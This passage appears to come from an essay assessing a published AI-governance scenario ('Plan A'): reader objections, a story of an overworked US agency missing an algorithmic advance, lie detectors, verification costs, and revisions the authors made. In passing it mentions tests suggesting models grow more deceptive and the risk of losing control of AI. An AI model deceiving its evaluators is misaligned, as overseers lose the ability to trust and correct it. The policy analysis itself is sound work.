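Several readers preferred Plan S. One suggested that the two countries could destroy many of their chips, the factories that make them, and the machines those factories need. If the agreement later failed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate again. The authors answered that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. They worried mainly that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be a much greater advantage in a world that had given up advanced computing. The reader thought that spies would probably discover such a project and that the other powers would bomb it.

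The same reader then wrote their own story about how Plan A could fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the method also makes the model smarter, and write to the American agency in charge. The agency has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they care about a data centre in the ocean that is harming fish. By the time the agency has contacted the Indian regulator, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. Tests a month later suggest that the models may be getting more deceptive. After another month, the agency calls the President, who is busy with a war and a speech about the fish.

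This story is harder to dismiss because nobody in it is wicked or especially foolish. The reader concluded that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, and trusted governments much more to track physical objects like chips. The reader doubted that even excellent AI assistants would fix the agency's dysfunction, though a defender of Plan A could argue that they would.

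The story became more damaging after a reported concession by Dean, a co-author. Publishing all research should discourage companies from investing in new algorithms, because rivals can copy them. But someone from a podcast that had interviewed Dean argued that researchers like to publish, so openness might attract them. According to this person's comment on LessWrong, Dean found the argument compelling and agreed that regulation, not just transparency, is essential to slowing algorithmic progress. That makes the agency with the fish more important to the plan.

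Readers also had trouble working out which details mattered. One asked why the section on 2037 spends so long on reliable lie detectors. The authors replied that these were an example of how AI might change society, and that whether Plan A is a good idea doesn't particularly depend on them. In another reply, however, they named lie detectors as one reason for being very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists. They thought a secret project would likely be detected even without lie detectors, but were less sure. They also gave reliable ones only about a two-in-three chance of being developed under the plan. The authors had warned in 2025 that a scenario doesn't show which details a plan depends on, and they don't seem to have been entirely clear themselves about how much Plan A depends on lie detectors.

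### What the writing changed

If writing a scenario tests a plan, it should sometimes change the plan. The authors have described several changes to the plan or to their opinions of it.

| Change | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Work on verification technology begins earlier in the story and becomes a priority now | Writing the events in order |
| Kokotajlo would regulate AI in the United States first, then invite China to match it | Second thoughts about the finished story, and criticism of how it presents the race |
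| Dean reportedly accepts that transparency can't slow algorithms enough by itself | An argument put to him on a podcast |
| The authors agree to credit an earlier proposal for deterrence | A complaint from one of the people who wrote it |
| Kokotajlo considers Plan A likelier and Plan D less likely | The attack on Hugging Face |

Only the change to verification clearly came from writing the scenario. This discovery was useful because engineers can start developing the technology whether or not anyone adopts Plan A. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

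Kokotajlo changed his mind about domestic regulation after publication, but the story seems to have helped, because it is easier to notice that a plan does things in the wrong order when it is written out year by year. In the story, almost nothing important happens until the deal with China. He told Lawfare that he now regrets this, because a country that has already regulated its own companies would find it easier to get a deal. Richard Ngo had also argued that the group's work reinforces a harmful idea of a race with China, when whoever "wins" would lose control of the AI. Kokotajlo thought Ngo might be right.

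Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Dan Hendrycks complained on LessWrong that the section on destroying data centres didn't mention this proposal, although he had raised it before publication. The section's authors apologised and promised a footnote.

Writing the scenario may also have led to the kill switches. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in the 80,000 Hours interview that they made progress reversible in response to a danger the rest of the plan creates, since delay lets chips accumulate. A writer who keeps asking what happens next could well find such a problem, but he didn't say that they found it this way.

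On this evidence, the exercise tested the technical and diplomatic parts of the plan to some extent, but mostly just illustrated the politics. Writers can't discover how a president might wreck the agreement if they have decided in advance that presidents will behave well. Readers did much of the adversarial work, including a story about an overworked agency. They could do it only because the published scenario was much more specific than general support for "international cooperation on AI".

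Kokotajlo seems to agree that the plan needs a harder test. In the Lawfare interview, he said he hoped people would go beyond written scenarios to war games in which someone is assigned to break the plan. The AI Futures Project could start a tabletop exercise in 2030, just after the two countries sign, and let the American player nationalise the companies, hide chips or abandon the deal after an election. If the agreement rarely survived until 2040, the project would learn more from that than from another scenario in which it survives.
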